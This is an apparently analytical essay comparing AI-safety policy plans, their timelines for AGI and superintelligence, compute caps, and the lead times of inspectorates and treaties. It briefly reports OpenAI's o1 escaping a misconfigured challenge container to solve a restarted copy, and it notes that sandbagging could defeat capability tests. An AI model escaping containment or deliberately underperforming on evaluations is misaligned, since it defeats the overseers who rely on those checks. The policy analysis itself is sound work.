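Miotti calls the 20 years a "forcing function". People who write AI policy often settle for vague ideas, and a number makes them check their work. With one, ControlAI could check whether anyone could still build superintelligence within 20 years if governments adopted all of its measures, rather than only whether the measures would help somewhat.

Miotti bases the figure of 20 years on how long governments take to act. They would have to pass strict laws in every major AI country, agree on a worldwide system, and pay for the science that safe AI needs. He thinks they could do all this in less than 20 years if they hurried, but people usually underestimate how long their plans will take, and this deadline is too important to miss. People who know how institutions get built tend to think that even 20 years might be too short.

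A Narrow Path bases its figure of about 20 years on how long the work takes, and its forecast only affects when the work has to start. If Miotti instead expected superintelligence between 2035 and 2050, he would presumably still want about 20 years, but governments could start a little later.

ControlAI calls its three steps Phases 0, 1 and 2. The national laws of Phase 0 must hold for the full 20 years. Phase 1 adds two international bodies. An inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would track chips and check that countries enforced the rules. A joint laboratory called GUARD would do research too risky for private companies and share what it had proved safe with member countries. Phase 2 is the scientific work on AI that people can control.

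Most of the scientific time would go into working out how to measure intelligence. Miotti thinks people can't yet do this properly, just as they couldn't measure temperature properly until a few centuries ago. With a good measure, regulators could work out how intelligent an AI has to be before it can overpower people, and set the legal limit some way below that. The plan sets no date for building superintelligence.

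Miotti also gives a reason for acting immediately that depends little on the forecast. To the objection that a worldwide ban would need authoritarian control over technology, he replies that countries already stop people from building nuclear weapons in their backyards, and that waiting would make the problem worse. As long as dangerous AI needs large data centers, inspectors can watch those and leave everyone else alone. If it spreads to ordinary homes, governments would need far more surveillance than today to contain it.

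### How the limits are supposed to hold

The Phase 0 rules would prohibit AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of the computer system it runs in, and "unbounded" AI, whose abilities the developer can't predict before releasing it. They would also limit how generally intelligent any AI could be.

Miotti considers the bans on self-improvement and escape essential because an AI that could do either would make the other limits useless. OpenAI had just reported a small example of escape. When it gave its o1 model a misconfigured hacking challenge, the model gained control of the surrounding system, started a new copy of the challenge and solved that instead. The model broke through one layer of containment but never left the server.

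A narrow system can easily meet the rule on unbounded AI. An AI trained only on cancer scans will not hack a bank. The maker of a general model would have to show that it lacks each dangerous ability, perhaps by proving that the training data contained no chemistry.

To limit general intelligence, ControlAI relies mainly on restricting computing power, because chips are physical objects that few companies can make. It would cap the computing power of each data center as well as the size of each training run. Inspectors could then calculate the "breakout time", a term borrowed from nuclear arms control for how long a violator would need to train a prohibited model. If the largest legal data center would take ten years, a company that secretly doubled its chips would still need five, giving inspectors many chances to notice. Governments could start with on-site inspectors and later use chips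 that report what they are computing. Splitting the training across many data centers would be possible but inefficient, because information moves much more slowly over the internet than between neighboring chips.

This arithmetic assumes that training methods stay the same. One LessWrong reader considered this the plan's main weakness, since monitoring large data centers doesn't stop people from finding better algorithms. Miotti accepts that computation is only a proxy for intelligence. As a backstop, he wants governments to compare AI with remote workers on the same tasks. If the AI did better, the law would treat it as over the limit, however little computation its developer had used.

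The test is sensible, but it might come too late. Miotti thinks that AI as capable as a person could do AI research and speed up its own development, so an AI that outperforms remote workers is in what he calls "the danger territory". The test is also hard to reconcile with his promise that, at current rates, AI would still automate the vast majority of work during the 20 years. Specialized systems would have to do most of that work, because general systems good enough to replace remote workers would be over the limit.

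The ban on AI improving AI drew the most criticism in the discussion of *A Narrow Path*. One reader thought it would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. ControlAI's staff replied that they had narrowed it to "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimization instead of written by hand. The reader pointed out that this covers nearly every useful AI, including ChatGPT. In Miotti's examples, a company couldn't have GPT-4 do much of the work on GPT-5, but it could have AI transcribe a meeting of GPT-5's developers. He would leave the many cases in between to the courts.

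This ban would have disrupted AI companies much less in 2024 than it would now. By June 2026, according to Amodei, AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies, so adopting the ban today would require them to give up their normal way of working.

### Would they last 20 years?

In June 2025 Apart Research, which runs short research competitions on AI safety, held one on finding faults in ControlAI's plan. Gideon Daniel Giftson T submitted an entry reviewing all six of the plan's policies. According to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research*, the entry found vague definitions, unsound technical rules, unfair licensing, too little incentive for countries to join the treaty, and no preparation for unexpected events. It recommended oversight that starts at chip manufacturing, and a halt to general AI until researchers have better tools for analyzing it. Giftson concluded that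 even with these changes, the plan "still won't guarantee the prevention of ASI for 20 years".

A guarantee is a very high standard, and this was one person's competition entry. ControlAI claims only that its measures "should" work if governments carry them out correctly. A reviewer singled out two specific problems that are more damaging: "sandbagging", in which an AI does worse on a test than it could, and the lack of incentives to join the treaty. Sandbagging would defeat the remote-worker test, the backstop for the limits on computation. Miotti had partly answered the complaint about incentives the year before by saying that members would share in GUARD's discoveries. But GUARD belongs to Phase 1, and countries would have to restrict their own companies before it had discovered anything.

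Another entrant looked at how the plan would work in China and found that the country's reason to stay in the agreement could weaken over the 20 years. China can't yet make enough advanced chips, so it benefits from an agreement that keeps foreign ones coming. If it learns to make its own, that reason disappears. The entrant also doubted that China would allow the independent regulators ControlAI wants. During the country's air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent in its own inspectors. The entrant suggested asking for competence and verification instead of independence, as already happens in China's nuclear power industry, where regulators answer to the Party and the IAEA sends inspectors.

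Miotti cites nuclear inspections, the international ban on biological weapons, and national bans on human cloning as evidence that such rules can last. These precedents show that states can give up a useful technology for decades. The biological weapons ban is less reassuring than he suggests, though, because the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons program for most of the next two decades. The world survived that program, but on ControlAI's view of superintelligence, it wouldn't survive one successful secret project to build it.

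### Persuading lawmakers first

By 2025 no government had adopted the plan, and ControlAI began trying to persuade one to. Its *The Direct Institutional Plan* calls for people to write policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then inform everyone involved in making laws and ask them to take a position.

The policies are largely those of Phase 0. Countries would ban deliberate attempts to build superintelligence and prohibit precursors such as automated AI research. Companies would need licenses for advanced AI and would have to show, before running a model, that it wouldn't use forbidden abilities. National laws still come before the treaty. The campaign at the start is new, and any citizen or group can join it without waiting for ControlAI. The 20-year figure and the range of three to 15 years are gone. ControlAI refers only to what could happen if companies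 build superintelligence "in the next few years".

ControlAI tried this out in Britain. In less than three months, more than 20 parliamentarians publicly supported its campaign, over a third of those it had briefed. That is a high success rate for such an alarming message, but the pace is a problem. If all of them had been members of the House of Commons, and 20 more had joined every three months, winning over a majority of the 650 members would have taken about four years. That would be 2029, within Miotti's range, with one country persuaded and no treaty. Volunteers could speed this up, but supporting a campaign is much easier than voting for a law that closes down part of an industry.

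In an essay on its campaign's design, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *ControlAI*, ControlAI criticizes other people's plans as slow, partial, secretive and undemocratic. Its example is testing organizations like METR, which might detect a dangerous AI but can't make anyone act on the result. That's a fair criticism of testing as a complete plan. The complaint about speed is harder to accept, because ControlAI's own plan to persuade parliaments one member at a time also looks slow.

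### Aguirre's short path to AGI

Aguirre calls the path from current systems to AGI "shockingly short and predictable". He points out that AI has begun to match or exceed people at many kinds of thinking, and that companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year in improving it. He argues that society isn't ready, and that things could go badly if companies build AGI very soon.

Aguirre defines AGI as AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, which helps explain why it looks close. Of these, a chess program has only intelligence. A self-driving car is also autonomous but can only drive, while a chatbot can discuss almost anything but mostly acts only when prompted. By March 2025 companies already had models that were general and fairly intelligent, so by this definition the models mainly lacked autonomy. Kokotajlo had reached much the same conclusion a year earlier.

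The definition also leaves companies free to build "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three properties. Tool AI can even be general and very capable if developers assemble it from parts that aren't individually close to AGI. Aguirre wants people to make the key decisions and guaranteed limits on whatever the system does alone.

His measures would take effect at very different speeds:

| Measure | What it does | What it needs first |
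|---|---|---|
| Pause | American companies, and foreign ones that do business in the US or use American-made chips, stop starting training runs above the cap | A request from the president's administration |
| Compute accounting and licensing | Developers track and report the computation they use | An executive order or an existing agency, and about a year |
| Controls built into chips | A chip licenses a set amount of computation and then needs new permission | Suitable hardware and software, and someone to grant permission |
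| Strict liability | Developers of AI with all three properties pay for the harm it does, even if they were careful | New laws, and courts to apply them |
| Tiered safety rules | Requirements get stricter as the risk increases | Regulators who can judge the risk |
| Worldwide caps | Other countries adopt the same limits | International agreement |

The fastest measure, a pause, is also the most fragile. In Aguirre's example of how to begin, the United States pauses on grounds of national security, then asks other countries to do the same and warns them that it might lift the pause if they refuse. The warning gives them a reason to agree, but it also means the pause might last only a few months.

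### What the caps reveal about his date

The example in Keep the Future Human caps training at 10²⁷ FLOP and running an AI at 10²⁰ operations per second. The training cap is 25 to 125 times what OpenAI used for GPT-4, by Epoch AI's estimate, and a thousand times MIRI's ceiling. At the long-term growth rate of half an order of magnitude a year, companies would reach the cap about three to four years after GPT-4, between 2025 and 2027. Aguirre therefore set the cap just ahead of the industry, where it would stop the next generation or two of models. If he had thought that AGI needed 10,000 times more computation, he could have set the cap much higher and let companies continue for years. He gives no year for AGI in this example, but the cap makes sense only if AGI could be close.

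The cap on running AI looks much looser. An AI with a trillion parameters does roughly two trillion operations for each token it produces, so the cap would allow 50 million tokens a second. By Aschenbrenner's estimate of how fast people think, that matches the thinking of 30 million people. Real systems waste much of their chips' capacity, but even a tenth of that output would match three million people. If someone trained an AGI below the training cap, the running cap would do little to contain it.

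The breakout time is also short, because a cluster just fast enough to reach the running cap could perform 10²⁷ operations in 116 days. ControlAI wants a breakout time of years, to give inspectors time to catch cheating. Under Aguirre's numbers they would have less than four months, which is why he needs controls in the chips themselves that would stop the AI when its license ran out, even if no inspector had noticed anything. Those controls take longer to introduce than a pause, so in the early years the caps would depend mostly on companies obeying them.

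### From six months to no date

The public demands of Aguirre's Future of Life Institute have changed in a similar direction. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It asked developers and outside experts to use the time to agree on safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't pause quickly, but the labs continued training.

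Six months might have been long enough to write some protocols, but not to create an inspectorate or settle how to control AI. In October 2025 the institute's Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people could do it safely and controllably. The statement set no fixed length for the ban.

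Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2060 could both sign that statement. That makes it useful as a petition but less useful to an official deciding how many inspectors to hire this year. The statement is also narrower than Aguirre's essay, since he would stop AGI as well.

### A period or a condition?

ControlAI's 20-year timeline differs less from Aguirre's open-ended caps than it appears to. Miotti agreed when an interviewer for the Future of Life Institute suggested that nobody should build superintelligence until the problems are solved, and that 20 years was mainly something for people to unite around. So he presumably wouldn't let the rules lapse in year 20 if nobody knew how to control AI by then.

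Still, a fixed period has practical advantages. Officials can ask whether the inspections will still work in year 15, and researchers know how long they have. It would also be obvious that the plan had failed if someone built a superintelligence in year eight. The risk is that when the period ends, companies could argue that time is up even if the science isn't finished. A pause that lasts until a condition is met, like MIRI's, has no such deadline, but people could argue indefinitely about whether the condition has been met.

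The choice matters most if the near dates are wrong. Suppose governments adopt both plans in 2027, but superintelligence wouldn't have arrived until 2050 even without them. Taken literally, ControlAI's 20 years would end in 2047, three years too early. Aguirre's caps would still be in force in 2050, but they would also have blocked larger models for 23 years, even though those models would not have been superintelligent.

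## How far apart are the dates once the definitions are matched?

ControlAI's range of three to 15 years is for superintelligence. The forecasts Aguirre relies on are for AGI, Anthropic's are for powerful AI, and OpenAI's firmest date is for a system that does AI research. Anyone who compares only the years is comparing different events, some of which might come years before others.

### What each plan dates

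The definitions differ in how many kinds of work the AI can do, how well it does them, how long it can work without help, how many copies run, and how fast they run.

| Term | Breadth | Skill | Autonomy | Copies and speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's AGI | An AI researcher's whole job, and by another passage nearly every remote job | PhDs and the best experts | Weeks on one problem | Outside the definition, but he expects the equivalent of 100 million researchers |
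| Anthropic's powerful AI | Most disciplines | Nobel Prize winner or better | Hours, days or weeks | Millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed |
| OpenAI's AGI | Most economically valuable work | Better than "humans" | "Highly autonomous" | – |
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | AI research | – | Whole projects, under human supervision | – |
| Aguirre's full AGI | Roughly all intellectual tasks | Top expert or better | Complete, including learning new skills | – |
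| MIRI's AGI | The vast majority of intellectual tasks | About human | Enough to replace any remote worker | – |
| MIRI's superintelligence | All strategically relevant activities | Substantially beyond humanity | – | – |

Aschenbrenner gives two standards for AGI in "I. From GPT-4 to AGI", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He says AGI means AI that could fully do the work of an AI researcher, but he also predicts that the same systems will automate basically every job people can do remotely. His argument depends only on the first standard, which AI could meet years before the second.

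OpenAI's definition of AGI is the loosest. It doesn't specify which humans the AI has to outperform, and "most" work might not include AI research. Aguirre, who quotes the definition, also cites leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that brings OpenAI $100 billion, which very good chatbots could do.

Autonomy is harder to achieve than it looks. Aguirre points out that an AI that gets each step of a 20-step task right 97% of the time will complete the whole task only about half the time. So an AI could match experts on every exam and still be unable to do an expert's job for a week.

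Only Anthropic's definition includes the number of copies and their speed, although these matter about as much as skill, since a single Nobel-level AI working at human speed would add just one excellent scientist. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, infers from Anthropic's description that there would be enough copies to do perhaps a quarter or more of the white-collar work that Americans can do remotely. Aschenbrenner expects something similar, suggesting that a company could run a million automated researchers at 100 times human speed instead of a larger number at about five times.

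Aguirre's minimum for superintelligence is a large number of AGIs that are each much better than the top human expert and run at 100 times human speed. His definition refers to Amodei's "country of geniuses", so Anthropic's powerful AI is close to what Aguirre would call superintelligence.

### A common ladder

The AI Futures Project's milestones can serve as a common scale. It starts with the automated coder (AC), followed by the "superhuman AI researcher", which makes human AI researchers obsolete, then TED-AI, which matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and finally superintelligence (ASI). At virtually all cognitive tasks, an ASI must exceed the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

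If a median professional scored 100 on some scale and the best human scored 150, an ASI would score 250. Nobody has such a scale for most kinds of work, so people would have to use their judgment to decide whether AI had reached that level.

OpenAI's automated AI researcher probably ranks slightly below the milestone of the same name, because OpenAI says the system can work under human supervision. If the supervisors had to choose all the experiments, it might be no better than an automated coder. Aschenbrenner's AGI fits the researcher milestone by his first standard and comes close to TED-AI by his second.

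Anthropic's powerful AI is roughly a TED-AI. Anthropic's "most disciplines" covers less than TED-AI's "virtually all cognitive tasks", but the millions of fast copies make up for some of the difference. Powerful AI would already be near the top of the ladder on Aguirre's view of superintelligence.

Aguirre's definition of full AGI is almost identical to TED-AI, but his date comes from Metaculus forecasts for a weaker standard. The harder of the two questions he uses requires an AI that can pass a long Turing test, answer exam questions, write programs and assemble a model car. An AI could do all that without matching top experts at everything, so forecasters who accept his date should expect full AGI, as he defines it, to arrive somewhat later.

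MIRI and ControlAI both give dates for superintelligence itself. MIRI's Barnett and Scher compare it with humanity as a whole rather than with the best individuals, so their standard is slightly higher than the AI Futures Project's. ControlAI took the earliest date in its range from Sam Altman, so that date applies to whatever he meant by "superintelligence".

### From each date to superintelligence

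Converting the dates requires choosing a takeoff length, measured here from the automated coder to ASI. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that takeoff would last less than one year and a 60% chance that it would last less than three. Barnett and Scher expect AI to go from around human level to superhuman in less than a decade, and potentially much faster. One-year and five-year takeoffs are therefore both reasonable cases to try.

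Matching the dates also requires assuming how the milestones are spaced within a takeoff. In the takeoff forecast for *AI 2027*, the AI researcher arrived four months into a 13-month takeoff, about a third of the way through. Putting TED-AI two-thirds of the way through is a guess, though a natural one. With this spacing, ASI comes eight months after the AI researcher and four months after TED-AI in a one-year takeoff, or 40 and 20 months after them in a five-year takeoff.

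Aschenbrenner's date for AGI is the end of 2027. If his AGI is an automated AI researcher, superintelligence arrives eight months later, in August 2028, with a one-year takeoff, and 40 months later, in April 2031, with a five-year takeoff. His own forecast of superintelligence by the end of the decade falls between the two. If his AGI is closer to TED-AI, the dates become April 2028 and August 2029, so the choice between the two milestones moves the date of superintelligence by up to 20 months.

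| Plan or forecaster | What it dates | Its own date | ASI, one-year takeoff | ASI, five-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Automated AI researcher | End of 2027 | August 2028 | April 2031 |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | TED-AI | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | November 2027 to November 2028 | March 2029 to March 2030 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | November 2028 | July 2031 |
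| Aguirre | TED-AI | About March 2030 | July 2030 | November 2031 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | TED-AI | Mid-2029 | November 2029 | March 2031 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | TED-AI | Mid-2033 | November 2033 | March 2035 |
| *AI 2040*, default course | ASI | 2030 | 2030 | 2030 |
| MIRI, on a rough reading of its wording | ASI | 2030 to 2033 | 2030 to 2033 | 2030 to 2033 |
| ControlAI | ASI | Late 2027 to late 2039 | Late 2027 to late 2039 | Late 2027 to late 2039 |

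Aguirre's date comes from his March 2025 statement that forecasters gave AGI a 50% chance within two to five years, depending on the definition. The table uses five years because his own definition is the stricter one. The Kokotajlo and Lifland dates come from the AI Futures Project's April update.

The conversion makes the events comparable, but the dates still mix medians, targets and looser claims. The even spacing is also open to dispute. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's April update gave dates close to Lifland's for both milestones, but put the automated coder earlier and TED-AI later, which leaves a longer gap between them.

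The five-year column may be too slow. Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the forecast by Lifland and colleagues, thinks that even the part from automated coder to TED-AI is quite unlikely to take five years or more once AI also helps to design and make chips. But he also worries about unknown delays, and gave a quarter of his simulations a minimum of six months for that part. The team had recently found one such delay, the time needed to retrain models with newly discovered algorithms, and this made its forecast takeoff somewhat slower.

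### Which differences shrink?

The dates Aguirre and Aschenbrenner give are about 26 months apart, but Aguirre's is for something closer to superintelligence. Matching the definitions reduces the gap to 22 months if takeoff lasts one year, and to six months if it lasts five. So if takeoff is slow, most of their apparent disagreement about timing comes from using different definitions.

Matching the definitions can also reveal a disagreement. Anthropic's range is centered on the end of 2027, which is also Aschenbrenner's date, but it refers to a more advanced system than his. At the same takeoff speed, Anthropic therefore expects superintelligence four to 20 months sooner than he does. OpenAI's target is three months after his date at any takeoff speed, because both dates are for an AI researcher.

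Matching the definitions doesn't shrink the gap of about four years between Kokotajlo and Lifland, because they already use the same one. They also run the same model and work together, so the gap reflects a real disagreement about timing. It is larger than any gap in the converted columns between Aschenbrenner, Anthropic, OpenAI and Aguirre, whose dates all fall between late 2027 and late 2031. MIRI's rough range overlaps with that period, and only ControlAI's extends far beyond it.

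People who write plans for superintelligence are more likely than others to think it is near. This could explain some of the agreement, so forecasts from outside the plans are a useful check. According to the AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts, Lifland's median in 2021 was so late partly because he assumed that people interested in AI safety were a biased sample.

### Forecasts from outside the plans

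*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median arrival date for AGI of 2050 among its panel of experts and 2047 among superforecasters. It defines AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance.

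Without that assumption, the median is later. The overall chance of AGI reaches 50% at the date by which it has arrived in 62.5% of the cases where it arrives this century. Half of all this century's cases fall after 2050. If that half were spread evenly up to 2100, the overall median would be about 2062, but it would be earlier if most of them came soon after 2050.

The panel's definition of AGI requires less skill than TED-AI, which has to match the top experts, but slightly more breadth, since "every" occupation allows no exceptions. The two definitions are close enough to compare. Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI is about 21 years earlier than the panel's median for AGI, and Lifland's is about 17 years earlier. Even if the panel's AGI were as hard to build as superintelligence, a five-year takeoff would account for only 20 months of either gap.

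Some of the gap may come from what the forecasters assumed about politics. Lifland and colleagues now give default arrival dates, while the panel was presumably forecasting what will actually happen, including any regulation or war that slows AI down. This would make the panel's dates later even if its members agreed with Kokotajlo about the technology.

In late July 2026, the Metaculus community median was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", which has to pass a set of language tests and learn a video game, and October 2032 for the harder question that includes the model car. If the AI that arrives in October 2032 is anything from an automated coder to a TED-AI, superintelligence would follow between early 2033 and late 2037, slightly later than in most of the plans.

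AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023 and found a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. The two questions are almost the same, since occupations consist of tasks, but the answers are 69 years apart. Lawfare cites researchers, apparently from the same survey, who expect work like AI research to be automated in 2060, more than a decade after the date given for every task. People who give such answers probably haven't worked out a view of when AGI will arrive, so their dates deserve little weight as forecasts. Lawfare also mentions concern that the people who didn't respond might have answered differently.

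The comparisons below help to separate definitions from disagreement:

| Dates compared | Definitions | Forecasters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, August 2028 and October 2032 | Different | Same community | About 4 years |
| AI Impacts, 2047 and 2116 | Nearly the same | Same survey | 69 years |
| Kokotajlo, mid-2029, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2050 | Similar | Different | About 21 years |
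| Aschenbrenner, end of 2027, and surveyed researchers, 2060 | Similar: both concern AI research | Different | About 32 years |

Among people who expect AI to keep improving quickly, a stricter definition adds a few years to the forecast. That explains much of the spread between the plans' dates, but very little of the gap between the plans and the expert panel.

However, the conversion assumes a takeoff of five years or less. An expert might expect an automated coder in 2030 but think medicine, law and management will take another 20 years to automate. Her date for the panel's AGI would be 2050, but her date for a weaker AI would match Kokotajlo's almost exactly. The difference in definitions would explain nearly all of the gap between her 2050 date and his. She and Kokotajlo would still disagree about whether AI that automates its own development would quickly learn to do everything else.

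Two outside models give dates closer to the plans' dates than the surveys do. The AI Futures Project reports that Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model originally gave 2040 for AGI, but gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on computing power and algorithms. Epoch AI's GATE model gives 2034. Both models estimate how much computation AGI needs and how much AI will speed up its own development. They provide limited support for the early dates, because most of the plans' forecasters reason in much the same way and could share the same mistakes.

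Superforecasters have also underestimated AI, as they did with the mathematical Olympiad. The panel's estimate of 2050 is still better evidence than the 2023 survey, because it is recent and uses a clear definition, and it gives good reason to doubt that the agreement between the plans reflects what well-informed people in general believe.

### Is AI too uneven for a ladder?

Aguirre thinks "human-level" AI is a confused idea because people differ enormously in what they can do, and an AI can be far better than any of them at one task and much worse at another. Current systems easily beat people at arithmetic and memory. A single date for "AGI" hides differences between abilities. In March 2025, for example, he gave AI a 95% chance of reaching human-level reasoning just by scaling up existing techniques, but only a 10% chance of reaching human-level planning that way.

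AI may not acquire skills in the ladder's order either. The AI Futures Project's model puts coding before research taste, but Halstead cites early results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 already matched "expert humans" in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Companies still need their programmers, so AI may be closer to human level in research taste than in coding.

This objection doesn't change the order of the milestones, because each definition includes the one below it. AI that does all AI research has to do the coding, and AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks has to be able to do AI research. So a forecaster can't consistently expect TED-AI before an automated coder, however uneven AI's abilities turn out to be. The time between milestones is much less certain. If AI improves quickly at research but slowly at law, TED-AI could come long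 after the automated researcher, and the converted dates for Aschenbrenner and OpenAI would be too early.

Milestones defined as AI doing "most" of something are the least useful to forecast. AI could do most economically valuable work, and so meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, without being able to run a research program, or it could automate AI research while failing at most other jobs. The automated coder and the automated researcher are the most useful milestones to forecast, because a company would know whether it still needed staff for that work, and because a fast takeoff depends on them.

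Particular dangers can arise before any of these milestones. Claude Mythos Preview could already find serious security flaws while Anthropic still employed many programmers. A government worried about hacking or biological weapons needs separate estimates of when AI will have those abilities, because the converted dates don't cover them.

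## How does a near date favor emergency measures over slower institutions?

Most of the plans put superintelligence in the late 2020s or the 2030s, but the Forecasting Research Institute's experts don't expect even AGI until around 2050. Two officials who disagreed only about these dates would choose different policies, because many policies take years to set up.

The lead time of a measure is the time between the decision to adopt it and the day it works. If the lead time is longer than the wait for superintelligence, the measure comes too late to help. Suppose an international inspectorate would halve the risk of catastrophe but take four years to set up, while an export ban would cut the risk by a tenth and take a month. Someone who expects superintelligence in ten years will probably want the inspectorate, but someone who expects it in two years is left with the ban, because the inspectorate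 would not be ready in time. A near date therefore favors emergency measures, which people choose because they can take effect within months or a few years, often despite serious drawbacks.

### How long have comparable measures taken?

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. According to IAEA Bulletin's *Milestones in the History of the IAEA* (2016), 81 nations approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in October 1956, and it entered into force on 29 July 1957, nearly three years and eight months after the speech. The agency didn't open its laboratories until 1959.

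The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, took much longer. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* describes a Western proposal of August 1957 that included a promise not to hand nuclear weapons to other countries. The treaty entered into force in March 1970, and by then France and China had become nuclear powers too. The nuclear powers later agreed, one by one, to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect some of their facilities, and the agency's board didn't approve China's agreement until September 1988.

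The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was still worth having when it took effect in 1970, because the world had survived the arrival of a fourth and a fifth nuclear power and the treaty could help prevent a twentieth. People who think a single superintelligence could kill everyone can't count on a second chance like that, so the time it takes to set up an institution matters even more to them.

The EU took more than five years to give the European Commission power to enforce rules for general-purpose AI models, but about eight months to postpone duties for developers of "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The EU adopted it in June 2024, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and the Commission gained its enforcement power in August 2026. The high-risk duties were due to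 start that same month. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the proposal to postpone them to November 2025. In July 2026 the EU moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as toys and lifts, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

Illinois has a quicker timetable, at least on paper. The state enacted a law in 2026 that requires audits of AI developers from 2028.

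Governments can act much faster when they don't need a legislature's approval or other countries' cooperation. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced strict controls on sales of advanced chips to China, which took full effect within two weeks. In May 2023 the White House met with the heads of several AI companies, and eleven weeks later it announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of the most powerful models. Such measures can also disappear quickly. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

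The table applies these lead times to measures begun in March 2025, when Anthropic told the White House that powerful AI could arrive as soon as late 2026. The lead times for the agency, the treaty and the EU law are counted from the first formal proposal. Those for the export controls, the executive order and the Illinois law are counted from when officials announced or signed them, which makes these measures look somewhat faster than they were.

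| Measure | Lead time | Ready if begun in March 2025 | Running by early 2027? | By the start of 2030? | By 2042? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | 2 weeks | March 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voluntary commitments | 11 weeks | June 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reporting under an executive order | 3 months | June 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Audit law like Illinois's | Roughly 2 years | About March 2027 | Barely | Yes | Yes |
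| Inspectorate like the IAEA | 3 years 8 months | November 2028 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Powers like the Commission's over general-purpose models | 5 years 3 months | June 2030 | No | No | Yes |
| Duties like the EU's for high-risk AI | 6 years 7 months | October 2031 | No | No | Yes |
| Treaty like the NPT | 12 years 7 months | October 2037 | No | No | Yes |
| Inspection agreements with all five nuclear powers | 31 years | April 2056 | No | No | No |

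An inspectorate begun in March 2025 could have been ready more than a year before 2030, but nobody began one. If governments began one in January 2027 and worked at the same pace, it would be ready in September 2030. *AI 2040* has superintelligence arriving by default that year, so the inspectorate might come too late.

Governments might move faster than these precedents suggest if they were frightened enough. For about three years, the main obstacle to the NPT was a dispute over whether NATO members could share control of nuclear weapons. American and Soviet negotiators began private talks in the autumn of 1966 and tentatively agreed on the central provisions by the end of the year. But it took more than three further years to reassure allies, satisfy the countries without nuclear weapons and bring the treaty into force. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed American ratification.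 A deal between the United States and China could skip some of these steps, at least until other countries had to join.

### Do the plans fit their own dates?

The plans' main prescriptions fall into rough groups by lead time. The lead-time estimates come partly from the planners and partly from the precedents above.

| Lead time | Prescriptions |
|---|---|
| Days to months | Ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China (Anthropic); a pause at the president's request (Aguirre); a voluntary wait before using a new model for AI research (Amodei) |
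| One to three years | Compute accounting (Aguirre); gas-fired power plants (Aschenbrenner); equipment to verify a slowdown (*AI 2040*); independent evaluation required by law (Anthropic) |
| Several years or more | Strict liability that courts have tested (Aguirre); disease surveillance and hardened infrastructure (Anthropic); an inspectorate and joint laboratory (ControlAI); a worldwide treaty (MIRI) |

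Aschenbrenner's proposals fit his timeline best. He expects AGI by the end of 2027, and companies and the president could do most of what he wants without waiting for a treaty.

Anthropic's requests of March 2025 also fit its near date fairly well, because most of them were instructions that a president could give to existing agencies. For example, it wanted intelligence agencies to make foreign AI development a top priority, and a study of the security that might be needed to keep highly autonomous models under control. It needed Congress mainly for money, such as a larger budget for the bureau that enforces export controls.

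Amodei's June 2026 requests fit a near date less well, because Congress would have to give the government new powers, including fines based on a company's worldwide revenue that rise with repeated violations. To shorten the wait, Anthropic suggested that policymakers could begin with a lighter approach, and opposed overriding state laws until Congress had passed something at least as strong.

MIRI's and ControlAI's plans depend most on slow institutions. MIRI's draft agreement borrows from several treaties and institutions, including the IAEA, the NPT and the START treaties. Once in force, it would give a country only five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected violation, but governments would first have to negotiate it and build the inspectorate. If ControlAI's inspectorate took as long to set up as the IAEA did, it would not exist until September 2030, almost three years after the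 earliest date in ControlAI's range for superintelligence.

A group can expect superintelligence soon and still consistently favor a slow measure such as a treaty. A fast measure is better than a slow one only if it does some good. If nothing short of a worldwide halt would prevent extinction, a treaty with a one-in-four chance of being ready in time is better than a pledge that companies could sign next week but then ignore. MIRI and ControlAI believe something close to this. But their plans depend on superintelligence arriving late in the range of dates they give, or on governments moving faster than they did with nuclear weapons.

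### What is wrong with letting urgency decide?

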